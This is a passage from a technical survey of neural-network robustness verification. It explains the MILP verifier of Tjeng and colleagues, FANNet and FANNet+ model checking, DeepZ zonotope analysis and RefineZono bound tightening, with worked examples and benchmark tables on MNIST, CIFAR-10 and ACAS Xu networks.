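The bounds l and u determine how loose the first problem is. For a single neuron, it allows every pair (x, y) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so halving both bounds reduces it to a quarter. In the small network, interval arithmetic puts the input to z₄ between −3 and 3, but the true range is −2 to 2. When that input is 0, z₄ is also 0, but the triangle allows it to be as high as 1.5 with the interval bounds and 1 with the true ones. Smaller triangles allow fewer false solutions, so the solver has fewer cases to split. They also give tighter bounds in later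 layers, where more neurons may then be stable.

Tight bounds cost time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still uncertain. They measured the effect of each part of their method on an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLU neurons, at ε = 0.1:

| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Mean number of search nodes |
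|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds computed for all possible images, not just those within ε | 58 s, plus an hour of shared preparation | 650 |
| l and u replaced by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The last version, which several earlier MILP verifiers used, is slow because the range from −M to M always includes both signs, even for a stable neuron.

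The number of unstable neurons predicts running time better than network size does. Another classifier, also with 4,804 neurons but trained by a different method, took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. It had 546 unstable neurons on average, compared with 121 for the first. A network with 48,064 neurons took 46 seconds, while one with just 500 took 312 seconds, because nearly 300 of its neurons were unstable and the verifier could not rule out any rival label in advance.

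On small MNIST networks, the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It also worked on a network with 107,496 ReLU neurons for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. However, training that network for robustness had greatly reduced its accuracy, and it mislabelled 73% of the unaltered test images. The result shows that exact verification is possible at this size, but not that it is possible for a network accurate enough to be useful. RefineZono later used the same kind of integer program to tighten the bounds on individual neurons.

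### FANNet: noise as a transition system

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) uses input noise to build the transition system that strict model checking needs. Each transition from the initial state adds a noise pattern to the input and leads to a state for the resulting label. The property requires this label to be correct. If it is not, the model checker nuXmv returns the noise pattern responsible. FANNet starts with a wide range of noise and narrows it until nuXmv finds no counterexample.

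The case study is a classifier that distinguishes two types of leukaemia. It uses measurements of five genes and has 20 hidden neurons and two outputs. The network was trained on 38 samples and correctly labelled 94% of the 34 test samples. Noise of up to ±11% of each measurement never changed its answer on those correctly labelled samples.

This tolerance is an estimate because the model contains only whole-number percentages. For example, FANNet did not check a 10.5% change in one gene, although it lies inside the range. With 23 possible percentages for each of five genes, each sample has about 6.4 million noise patterns, few enough for a computer to test them all on such a small network. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) compared this exhaustive testing with FANNet in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*. They found that exhaustive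 testing was faster, although its running time grew more steeply as the noise range widened.

FANNet's difficulty is state explosion. With n noise patterns and C classes, its model has 1 + nC states and nC(nC + 1) transitions. For the leukaemia classifier at ±11%, the model has about 13 million states, and a sixth noisy gene would multiply that number by 23.

The 2023 paper's successor, FANNet+, represents the noise with symbols instead of listing every pattern. States with the same label then merge, which leaves 1 + C states for C classes, so a two-class classifier has three. The limits on the noise move into the formula, which now holds if either the label is always correct or the noise exceeds those limits. This formula is harder to check, but the model is so much smaller that verification became up to 8,000 times faster, with some runs shrinking from hours to seconds. The comparison used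 the leukaemia classifier, which has 141 parameters, and a heart-disease classifier with 622.

The paper also reports that FANNet+ can handle networks with about 80 times more parameters. These are the ACAS Xu networks, with 13,305 parameters and 300 ReLU neurons each, which Reluplex had verified six years earlier. FANNet+ lets some of their inputs vary freely and fixes the others at random values from successive segments of their ranges. Because this leaves most combinations of inputs unchecked, FANNet+ can find violations of the ACAS Xu rules but cannot prove that a rule holds. In her thesis, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, Naseer (2024) names limited scalability as the main challenge for formal methods and supplements model checking with analyses based on sampling.

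### Counterexamples and definite answers

When an exact method refutes a property, it returns an input that an engineer can examine. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which an ACAS Xu network violated property 8 and disagreed with the original lookup table. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Counterexamples can also show which errors a network tends to make. Naseer and colleagues collected large numbers of them for the leukaemia classifier and found that noise often made it mistake the rarer type for the more common one, but seldom the reverse. The likely cause is that about 70% of the training samples belonged to the common type.

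Definite answers matter most when the aim is to measure how robust a network is. An attack, a program that searches for misclassified images by heuristics, gives only a lower bound on the share of test images that are not robust. An approximate verifier gives an upper bound, since it also counts robust images that it fails to certify. Tjeng and colleagues found the exact share for four MNIST classifiers, each trained to withstand a different ε:

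| ε | Share found by attack | Exact share | Upper bound from an earlier approximate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.4, the attack missed a counterexample for about one test image in ten, and the approximate verifier failed to certify more than one in eight that were robust. Checking a full test set of this kind took about 10 hours on eight processors, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics card.

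With a time limit, an exact method can be as inconclusive as an approximate one. For the MNIST network with 500 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per image and could only narrow the share to between 14.36% and 30.81%. An approximate verifier designed for that network's training method certified 372 images on which the exact one ran out of time.

A definite answer can also be wrong if the solver contains an error. For property 4 on one of the ACAS Xu networks, both Reluplex and a newer solver, Marabou, reported no violation. FANNet+ found one, and Naseer and colleagues confirmed it with Marabou's own Python interface.

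## DeepZ: following a set of inputs through the network

DeepZ carries a description of the whole input set through the network once, layer by layer, and then checks the outputs, whereas exact solvers look for a single input that violates the property being verified.

Intervals, the simplest such description, do not record how the values of different neurons depend on each other. That is why they gave the loose bound z₃ ≥ 1 in the small network from the first section, where the true minimum is 2.

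### Affine forms with shared noise

A zonotope keeps such links by describing all neurons in terms of the same unknowns. Each neuron x has an affine form, written with a hat:

x̂ = α₀ + α₁η₁ + α₂η₂ + … + αₚηₚ

α₀ is the centre. The noise symbols η₁ to ηₚ can each take any value from −1 to 1, and the coefficients α₁ to αₚ determine how much each one changes the neuron's value. The neuron's range is the centre plus or minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The values of two neurons that share a noise symbol vary together. The zonotope is the set of all value combinations that the forms allow, and it is convex and symmetric about its centre.

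A zonotope represents a box of inputs with one noise symbol per input variable. In the small network, x₁ ranges from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 1, so x̂₁ = 1.5 + 0.5η₁ and x̂₂ = 0.5 + 0.5η₂. For an L∞ box around an MNIST picture, the zonotope has 784 noise symbols, one for each pixel, and represents the box exactly.

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, compare the common shapes on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. They also enclose the points in this zonotope:

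- x̂₁ = 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂
- x̂₂ = 2 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₃

It contains only seven such points, because the shared symbol η₁ excludes the corners (0, 3) and (2, 1). To reach (0, 3), for example, η₁ would have to be −1 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. A general polyhedron is more precise, with only five such points, but polyhedra were far too slow for neural networks. Gehr and colleagues found the analysis took several days even on their smallest networks.

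### Affine layers lose nothing

A weighted sum of affine forms is another affine form. The verifier multiplies each form by its weight, adds up the coefficients of each noise symbol, and adds the bias to the centre. The new zonotope contains exactly the images of the points in the old one. Opposite coefficients cancel, so for the network that adds x to −x, using x̂ = 0.5 + 0.5η gives a sum of exactly zero, whereas intervals gave [−1, 1].

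The first layer of the small network adds and subtracts the two inputs, which gives

- ẑ₁ = 2 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂
- ẑ₂ = 1 + 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂

Neither value is ever negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The value entering z₃ is z₁ + 3z₂ = 5 + 2η₁ − η₂. This form gives the exact range, 2 to 8, whereas intervals gave 1 to 9. This proves the property y₁ ≥ 1.5, which intervals left undecided.

Links between neurons are useful in other verifiers too. Lagrangian methods, which treat verification as an optimisation problem, usually handle each neuron independently and so lose these links. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses zonotopes in a Lagrangian method to keep some of the links.

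### Unstable neurons in AI2

The value entering z₄ is −z₁ + 2z₂, whose form is 0.5η₁ − 1.5η₂. It ranges from −2 to 2, so z₄ is unstable. ReLU leaves the positive part of the zonotope unchanged and sets the negative part to zero. The result is generally no longer symmetric, so no zonotope can describe it exactly.

AI2, the first verifier to apply zonotopes to large networks, used a generic method for this step:

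1. Cut the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is at least zero and a part where it is negative.
2. Keep the first part as it is, and set the neuron to zero in the second.
3. Enclose both parts in a single new zonotope, an operation called a join.

AI2 repeats these steps for each neuron of the layer in turn. The method works with any abstract domain that supports cutting and joining, which let Gehr and colleagues test boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra in the same program. It is slow and imprecise for zonotopes. Cutting a zonotope or taking the union of two does not usually produce another zonotope, so both the cut and the join add points that the network cannot reach.

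### DeepZ's rule for ReLU

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, which replaces the cut and the join with a formula. The formula computes the affine form of the neuron's output from that of its input and leaves every other form unchanged.

Let y = max(0, x), where x lies between l and u and l < 0 < u. DeepZ approximates y by the sum of a multiple λx̂, a constant and a term with one new noise symbol. Plotted against x, this sum is a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and two other sides of slope λ. For soundness, the parallelogram must contain the whole graph of ReLU between l and u.

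The required height of the band depends on how much y − λx varies along the graph. For a slope between 0 and 1, this quantity is −λl at x = l, 0 at x = 0, and (1 − λ)u at x = u. The band must therefore be as tall as the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u, and its area is this height times u − l. Raising λ increases −λl and reduces (1 − λ)u, so the area is smallest where the two are equal:

−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l)

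The height is then −ul/(u − l). Writing μ for half of it gives DeepZ's rule:

- λ = u/(u − l)
- μ = −ul/(2(u − l))
- ŷ = λx̂ + μ + μη_new

If x is never negative, the output has the same form as the input, and if x is never positive, the output is zero, with no approximation in either case.

For z₄, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5 and ẑ₄ = 0.5 + 0.25η₁ − 0.75η₂ + 0.5η₃. The margin, 3z₃ + z₄, has the form 15.5 + 6.25η₁ − 3.75η₂ + 0.5η₃, so its lower bound is 15.5 − 10.5 = 5. The interval lower bound was 3, and the true minimum is 6.

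The parallelogram's area is −ul, twice that of the triangle in the previous section. In the published NIPS reviews of *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), one reviewer asked why DeepZ does not use the tighter triangle. A triangle has no centre of symmetry, so an affine form cannot describe it. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes star sets, which extend zonotopes with linear constraints on the noise symbols and can represent the triangle. However, finding a neuron's range then requires solving linear programs, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values.

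DeepZ's rule takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols and can run on all neurons of a layer in parallel. Each unstable neuron adds one symbol to the computations in later layers. DeepZ rounds its coefficients outwards to keep the bounds sound despite rounding errors.

Choosing the smallest parallelogram is a heuristic, because it minimises the area for one neuron rather than the volume of the whole zonotope. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume but judged that it would take too much computation. It would also require changing the forms of other neurons. No single rule is always best. A rule that was always best would have to produce an output inside the overlap of all other sound rules' outputs, but the overlap of two zonotopes is not generally a zonotope.

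### Sigmoid and tanh

Some networks use smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Both curves are S-shaped, with a slope that increases up to x = 0 and decreases after it. Over any range from l to u, the slope is therefore smallest at l or u.

DeepZ uses that smallest slope for its band. Writing f for the activation function, the rule is:

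- λ = the smaller of f′(l) and f′(u)
- μ₁ = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))
- μ₂ = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))
- ŷ = λx̂ + μ₁ + μ₂η_new

The rule is sound because the slope of f is at least λ everywhere between l and u. The difference f(x) − λx therefore never decreases, so it stays between its values at l and u, which define the edges of the band. The output ranges from f(l) to f(u), as in the interval analysis. DeepZ's parallelogram has the smallest area of any with this output range.

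The band is narrow when the input range is short. For a sigmoid with inputs from −1 to 1, the rule gives 0.5 + 0.197x̂ with an error of at most 0.034. For inputs from −5 to 5, the smallest slope is 0.007 and the error can reach 0.46, so the result is little better than an interval.

Every sigmoid or tanh neuron adds a noise symbol unless its input is constant, so DeepZ's running time on these networks depends little on the robustness distance. With ReLU, a larger distance makes more neurons unstable, which slows the analysis. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that extends zonotopes to Transformers.

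### A network on which intervals do better

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced RefineZono, use a two-input example on which DeepZ fails. Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the task is to prove that x₁₁ is always greater than x₁₂:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ − x₆ + 1 and x₈ = x₅ − x₆ − 1
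- x₉ = ReLU(x₇) and x₁₀ = ReLU(x₈)
- x₁₁ = 2x₉ + x₁₀ + 1.25 and x₁₂ = x₉ − x₁₀ + 1

The paper applies one more ReLU to the outputs, which changes nothing because neither is ever negative.

DeepZ starts with x̂₁ = 0.5 + 0.5η₁ and x̂₂ = 0.5 + 0.5η₂, and proceeds as follows:

1. The first affine layer gives x̂₃ = 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂ and x̂₄ = 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂.
2. x₃ is never negative, so x̂₅ = x̂₃. x₄ ranges from −1 to 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and x̂₆ = 0.25 + 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂ + 0.25η₃.
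3. The next affine layer gives x̂₇ = 1.75 + 0.25η₁ + 0.75η₂ − 0.25η₃. The form x̂₈ is the same except that its centre is −0.25.
4. x₇ is at least 0.5, so x̂₉ = x̂₇. x₈ ranges from −1.5 to 1, so λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.3, and x̂₁₀ = 0.2 + 0.1η₁ + 0.3η₂ − 0.1η₃ + 0.3η₄.
5. The outputs are x̂₁₁ = 4.95 + 0.6η₁ + 1.8η₂ − 0.6η₃ + 0.3η₄ and x̂₁₂ = 2.55 + 0.15η₁ + 0.45η₂ − 0.15η₃ − 0.3η₄.

The form for x₁₁ has a lower bound of 1.65 and the form for x₁₂ has an upper bound of 3.6. The two ranges overlap, so comparing them does not prove the property.

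A fairer test is to bound the margin directly, by subtracting one output form from the other. The margin is x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25, and its form is 2.4 + 0.45η₁ + 1.35η₂ − 0.45η₃ + 0.6η₄. Its lower bound is −0.45, so DeepZ still cannot prove the property. Plain intervals can:

| Quantity | Intervals | DeepZ | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₆ | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x₉ | [0, 3] | [0.5, 3] | [1, 3] |
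| x₁₀ | [0, 1] | [−0.6, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x₁₁ | [1.25, 8.25] | [1.65, 8.25] | [3.25, 8.25] |
| x₁₂ | [0, 4] | [1.5, 3.6] | [2, 3] |
| Margin x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25 | [0.25, 5.25] | [−0.45, 5.25] | [1.25, 5.25] |

Interval bounds are looser than DeepZ's on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₂ but tighter on the margin, which decides the proof. DeepZ does worse on the margin because its parallelogram contains points with negative outputs. The lower edge is the line y = λx, which is below zero wherever x is negative. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but DeepZ's form for x₁₀ goes down to −0.6, and the margin counts x₁₀ twice. This loosens DeepZ's bound on the margin by 1.2, while its better bound on x₉ tightens it by only 0.5.

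The proof would have succeeded with a different slope. With λ = 0 for x₁₀, the band becomes a rectangle from 0 to 1, and the form is 0.5 + 0.5η₄. This form does not depend on x₈, and the rectangle has a larger area than the original band, but the lower bound on the margin rises to 0.75.

In their 2025 monograph, Singh, Laurel and colleagues acknowledge that DeepZ's ReLU rule is in theory no more precise than the interval rule. They attribute its better results in practice to the links it keeps, but their example does not show this advantage clearly. They fail to prove the property with intervals when they compare the ranges of the two outputs, then succeed with zonotopes by bounding the margin directly, with a lower bound of 0.11. The margin in that network is −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5, with x₅ at most 1.3 and x₆ at least 0. Intervals applied to this formula also prove the property, with a lower bound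 of 0.2, which is the true minimum, so the different results in the example come from the direct check on the margin rather than from the zonotope.

### Boxes and zonotopes on trained networks

Either method can do better on small examples. Gehr and colleagues compared them on trained networks by testing robustness to brightening. The test allows any pixel whose brightness is within δ of the maximum to become brighter, independently of the others. Ten images and six values of δ gave 60 properties for each dataset.

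On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, it proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. Some of the difference between the domains may come from the final check, because AI2 in effect compares separate output ranges when it uses boxes. Zonotopes helped less on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where both domains proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ.

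AI2 can also keep several zonotopes at once instead of joining them after every neuron. With up to 64 of them, it proved 45 properties on the large MNIST network. Reluplex, given an hour for each property, proved none, although it refuted some. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved 3.

In the same paper, Gehr and colleagues used zonotopes to compare training methods meant to protect a network against an attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack computes a direction in which the label is likely to change and moves the image along it. The images on this path form a line segment, which a zonotope can represent with one noise symbol. For 20 images, they measured how far along the segment AI2 could prove that the label stays the same. The average distance was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for one trained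 on a stronger, multi-step version of the attack. For two other training methods, it was 0.031 and 0.042.

### DeepZ's results in 2018

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. They compared it with AI2 and Fast-Lin, another verifier from 2018, on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units. AI2 was much slower and less precise. DeepZ and Fast-Lin were equally precise, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast.

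The tie with Fast-Lin is expected, since Fast-Lin bounds an unstable ReLU with the same two parallel lines. One NIPS reviewer noted that for ReLU networks DeepZ seemed equivalent, or very close, to existing work, and saw its novelty in the other activation functions and the protection against rounding errors. DeepZ also handled more kinds of network. Fast-Lin accepted only fully connected ReLU networks. AI2 also accepted convolutional networks, and DeepZ added residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

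The results on large networks attracted the most attention:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Images certified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST Skip (residual) | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

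The paper's count for the MNIST version of ConvBig appears too low. The layer sizes in the paper's appendix add up to 48,064, which is also the number in ETH Zurich's ERAN documentation. According to that documentation, the percentage ERAN reports is a share of the correctly classified images, so it can be higher than certified accuracy, which counts misclassified images as failures.

All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to certify with abstract interpretation. The table therefore shows only that DeepZ could certify large networks trained this way. Even with this training, the CIFAR-10 result is modest, since ε = 0.006 is about one and a half steps on a 256-level brightness scale.

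Training networks to resist attacks sometimes helped DeepZ certify more images, even though the training was not designed for certification. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units trained this way, DeepZ certified 95% of images at ε = 0.04. On CIFAR-10 networks of the same type, the training made little difference to how many images DeepZ could certify.

At ε = 0.1, DeepZ certified 82% of images for a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations, but only 33% for the same architecture with tanh. Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the tanh network was less robust or only harder to analyse, which cannot be determined from these figures alone. The rule is certainly looser for tanh. For inputs between −1 and 1, its band covers 45% of the output range for tanh, compared with 15% for the sigmoid.

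The reviewer suggested running attacks on the same images to help tell the two apart. ERAN now searches for a misclassified image whenever a proof fails. Loose bounds explain some of DeepZ's failures on ConvBig at ε = 0.3. According to ERAN's documentation, DeepPoly certified 43% of the images there and DeepZ certified 37%, so at least 6% of the images were robust but DeepZ failed to certify them.

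## RefineZono: tightening the bounds with integer and linear programs

Loose bounds on the input of an unstable neuron make DeepZ's parallelogram larger than necessary, and the error spreads to every later layer. RefineZono, which Singh and colleagues presented in 2019, keeps DeepZ's rule but gives it tighter bounds. It computes these bounds one neuron at a time by solving the integer and linear programs that exact verifiers use.

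### The order of the steps

RefineZono stores an affine form and a separate interval [l, u] for each neuron, and the neuron's value must satisfy both. The analysis proceeds from the inputs to the outputs:

1. In the first affine layer, DeepZ works alone. Its bounds there are already exact, because the input set is a box.
2. In the next few layers, DeepZ computes the forms and intervals, and a MILP solver then tightens the intervals of selected neurons.
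3. In later layers, the solver tightens intervals with linear programs, which are faster but less precise.
4. In any remaining layers, DeepZ works alone again, though it still benefits from the tighter results of earlier layers.

The user decides how many layers belong to each group. After each refinement, DeepZ's ReLU rule computes its slope λ and offset μ from the new bounds. Sometimes the new bounds show that a neuron is stable, so its ReLU needs no approximation.

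At the output, RefineZono checks whether the final shape contains a point where another class scores at least as high as the correct one. If it does, the user can accept "undecided" or pass the whole problem to the MILP solver for a definite answer.

### Two optimisation problems per neuron

Let φₖ stand for all the constraints up to layer k: the limits on the inputs, the equation of every affine layer and the equation y = max(0, x) for every ReLU. The best possible bounds on neuron i of layer k are the solutions of two problems:

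- l′ᵢ = the minimum of xᵢ subject to φₖ
- u′ᵢ = the maximum of xᵢ subject to φₖ

A layer with p neurons therefore requires solving 2p problems. The MILP version uses Tjeng and colleagues' encoding and sets its constants l and u to the bounds found so far. Each additional layer adds binary variables, so the problems become harder with depth. The LP version replaces each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation, so it needs no binary variables.

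*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) also reports that tightening every bound with MILP soon takes more time than it saves later, and it uses only linear programs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that even solving the linear programs takes a long time for deep and large networks, because there are two for each neuron.

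RefineZono limits solving time with timeouts, which do not make the bounds unsound. While a MILP solver minimises a value, it tracks the lowest value it has found and a floor that it has proved no solution can go below. Suppose it stops when the lowest value found is −0.8 and the proved floor is −1.1. The true minimum lies between them, so −1.1 is a valid lower bound for the neuron, assuming the solver makes no rounding errors. If DeepZ's own bound is tighter, RefineZono keeps that one.

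*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simpler scheme for a network's outputs. It limits each linear program to two seconds and uses the plain zonotope bound if the solver has not finished by then.

Timeouts also make the results depend on the computer. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which maintains ERAN, sets the default limit to one second and warns that results vary with processor speed. An image that RefineZono certifies on a fast machine may therefore remain undecided on a slow one.

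### Which neurons get the most time

RefineZono first discards every neuron whose input is never positive, since ReLU turns it into zero anyway. It ranks the remaining candidates in two ways:

- by the width of the interval, u − l, with the widest first
- by the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's outgoing weights, with the largest first

RefineZono adds each neuron's two ranks and gives the full time limit to the neurons with the smallest totals. A wide interval leaves more room for improvement, and large outgoing weights pass more of any error on to the next layer. The second group of neurons gets a shorter limit, a fixed fraction of the average time the solver needed for the first group.

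For the fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues used MILP in layers 2 to 4 and linear programs after that, with a full time limit of one second. The full limit applies to all candidates in layer 2, a fifth in layer 3 and a twenty-fifth in layer 4. It applies to all candidates again in layer 5, where the faster linear programs begin, and the share then halves with each layer. The other candidates get half the average time spent on those with the full limit. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the full limit was six seconds because colour pictures have more inputs and the problems are harder.

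Convolutional layers have too many candidates to refine, so Singh and colleagues tightened only the fully connected layers near the output. They allowed 10 seconds for each MILP. For the largest network, ConvSuper, they used linear programs with a limit of 15 seconds.

### The example network, refined

In the previous section's two-input example, DeepZ could not prove that x₁₁ is always greater than x₁₂. RefineZono starts the same way and reaches the second affine layer with x₇ between 0.5 and 3 and x₈ between −1.5 and 1.

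Both lower bounds are too low because of x₆. At the input (0, 0), x₄ is 0 and so is x₆, but DeepZ's parallelogram allows x₆ to be as high as 0.5. The MILP solver treats x₆ exactly. It is the only unstable neuron so far, so there is one binary variable and there are two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₇ = 2x₂ + 1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then x₇ = x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The minimum of x₇ is 1 in both cases, so the minimum of x₈ = x₇ − 2 is −1. A linear program would not have helped here, because the triangle has the same upper edge as the parallelogram and also allows x₆ = 0.5.

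With bounds of −1 and 1 for x₈, the ReLU rule gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and the parallelogram's area falls from 1.5 to 1. The new form is x̂₁₀ = 0.125 + 0.125η₁ + 0.375η₂ − 0.125η₃ + 0.25η₄. The outputs become

- x̂₁₁ = 4.875 + 0.625η₁ + 1.875η₂ − 0.625η₃ + 0.25η₄
- x̂₁₂ = 2.625 + 0.125η₁ + 0.375η₂ − 0.125η₃ − 0.25η₄

These forms put x₁₁ between 1.5 and 8.25 (the paper prints 1.75 for the lower bound) and x₁₂ between 1.75 and 3.5. The ranges still overlap, so RefineZono now bounds the outputs with linear programs. Their constraints include x₇ ≥ 1 from the MILP step, as well as x₁₀ ≥ 0 and x₁₀ ≥ x₈ from the triangle:

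- x₁₁ = 2x₇ + x₁₀ + 1.25 is at least 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25.
- x₁₂ = x₇ − x₁₀ + 1 is at most x₇ − x₈ + 1 = 3.

Since 3.25 is greater than 3, the property holds.

| Quantity | DeepZ | After MILP | After LP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₇ | [0.5, 3] | [1, 3] | – | [1, 3] |
| x₈ | [−1.5, 1] | [−1, 1] | – | [−1, 1] |
| x₁₀ | [−0.6, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | – | [0, 1] |
| x₁₁ | [1.65, 8.25] | [1.5, 8.25] | [3.25, 8.25] | [3.25, 8.25] |
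| x₁₂ | [1.5, 3.6] | [1.75, 3.5] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |

Both solver steps contribute to this proof. Without the MILP step, the linear programs could show only that x₁₁ is at least 2.25, which is less than 3.

The MILP step loosens the lower bound on x₁₁ from 1.65 to 1.5 because it changes the interval of x₈ but not its affine form, which still goes down to −1.5. After the MILP step, the ReLU rule multiplies that form by 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the form for x₁₀ goes down to −0.75, compared with −0.6 in DeepZ. The lower bound on the margin, x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25, also falls from −0.45 to −0.75 if it is computed from the affine forms alone.

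The stored intervals correct this. Because x₈ is at least −1, the lower edge of the parallelogram keeps x₁₀ at or above −0.5. With x₉ ≥ 1, the margin is then at least 1 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.25. This proves the property without the LP step. The paper's example needs the LP because it compares the two outputs separately.

### Complete checking

To get a definite answer, RefineZono first runs DeepZ on the whole network. If DeepZ fails, RefineZono encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), using DeepZ's bounds as constants. Singh and colleagues tested this on two small networks.

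The first was the ACAS Xu network for property 9, which requires it to advise "strong left" when an intruder is near. They divided the input region evenly into 6,300 smaller ones and proved the property on each, which took a total of 227 seconds. This was more than four times faster than the previous fastest verifier, which *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identifies as Neurify. ERAN's documentation now gives a time of nine seconds for this property. Splitting the region this way is practical because the network has only five inputs, but it would not work on an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels.

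The second was the 3×50 network for MNIST, with 160 neurons in all. At ε = 0.03, DeepZ alone certified fewer than 40% of the images, while every complete method certified 85%. They differed only in speed:

| Source of the bounds in the MILP | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 123 s |
| Linear programs | 35 s |
| DeepZ (RefineZono) | 28 s |

The two rival versions follow Tjeng and colleagues' approach, but Singh and colleagues implemented the bound computations themselves. Zonotopes clearly did better than intervals in this comparison. Their advantage over linear programs was modest and was measured on a single small network.

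On harder problems, spending more time on tighter bounds can help a verifier prove more instances in less total time. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) compares several sources of bounds for the same MILP verifier. With bounds from CROWN, which is as precise as DeepPoly, the verifier proved 62 instances and timed out on 23. With solver-tightened bounds for each neuron, it proved 79 and timed out on 6. The tightening took 121 seconds on average, but the total time still fell from 349 to 202 seconds. With a short time limit, the verifier proved more instances using the fast bounds.

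### Incomplete checking

For the other ten networks, Singh and colleagues chose values of ε at which complete checking was no longer feasible. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table gives the share of the remaining images that each verifier certified and its mean time per image. DeepPoly, which uses polyhedral bounds, appeared at about the same time as RefineZono.

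| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 (robustly trained) | 0.07 | 38%, 0.6 s | 53%, 0.3 s | 53%, 381 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.02 | 28%, 1.0 s | 44%, 0.3 s | 59%, 246 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 13%, 1.8 s | 32%, 0.5 s | 39%, 567 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
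| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6.0 s | 21%, 748 s |
| MNIST ConvBig (robustly trained) | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper (robustly trained) | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s | 97%, 665 s |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | 0.0012 | 31%, 4.0 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall (robustly trained) | 0.03 | 17%, 5.8 s | 21%, 20 s | 21%, 550 s |

RefineZono certified more images than DeepZ on every network except ConvSuper, where DeepZ already certified 97%. It certified more than DeepPoly on six networks and tied on four. On the 9×200 network, it certified more than three times as many images as DeepZ. It also beat DeepPoly there by eight percentage points, but took about 900 times as long.

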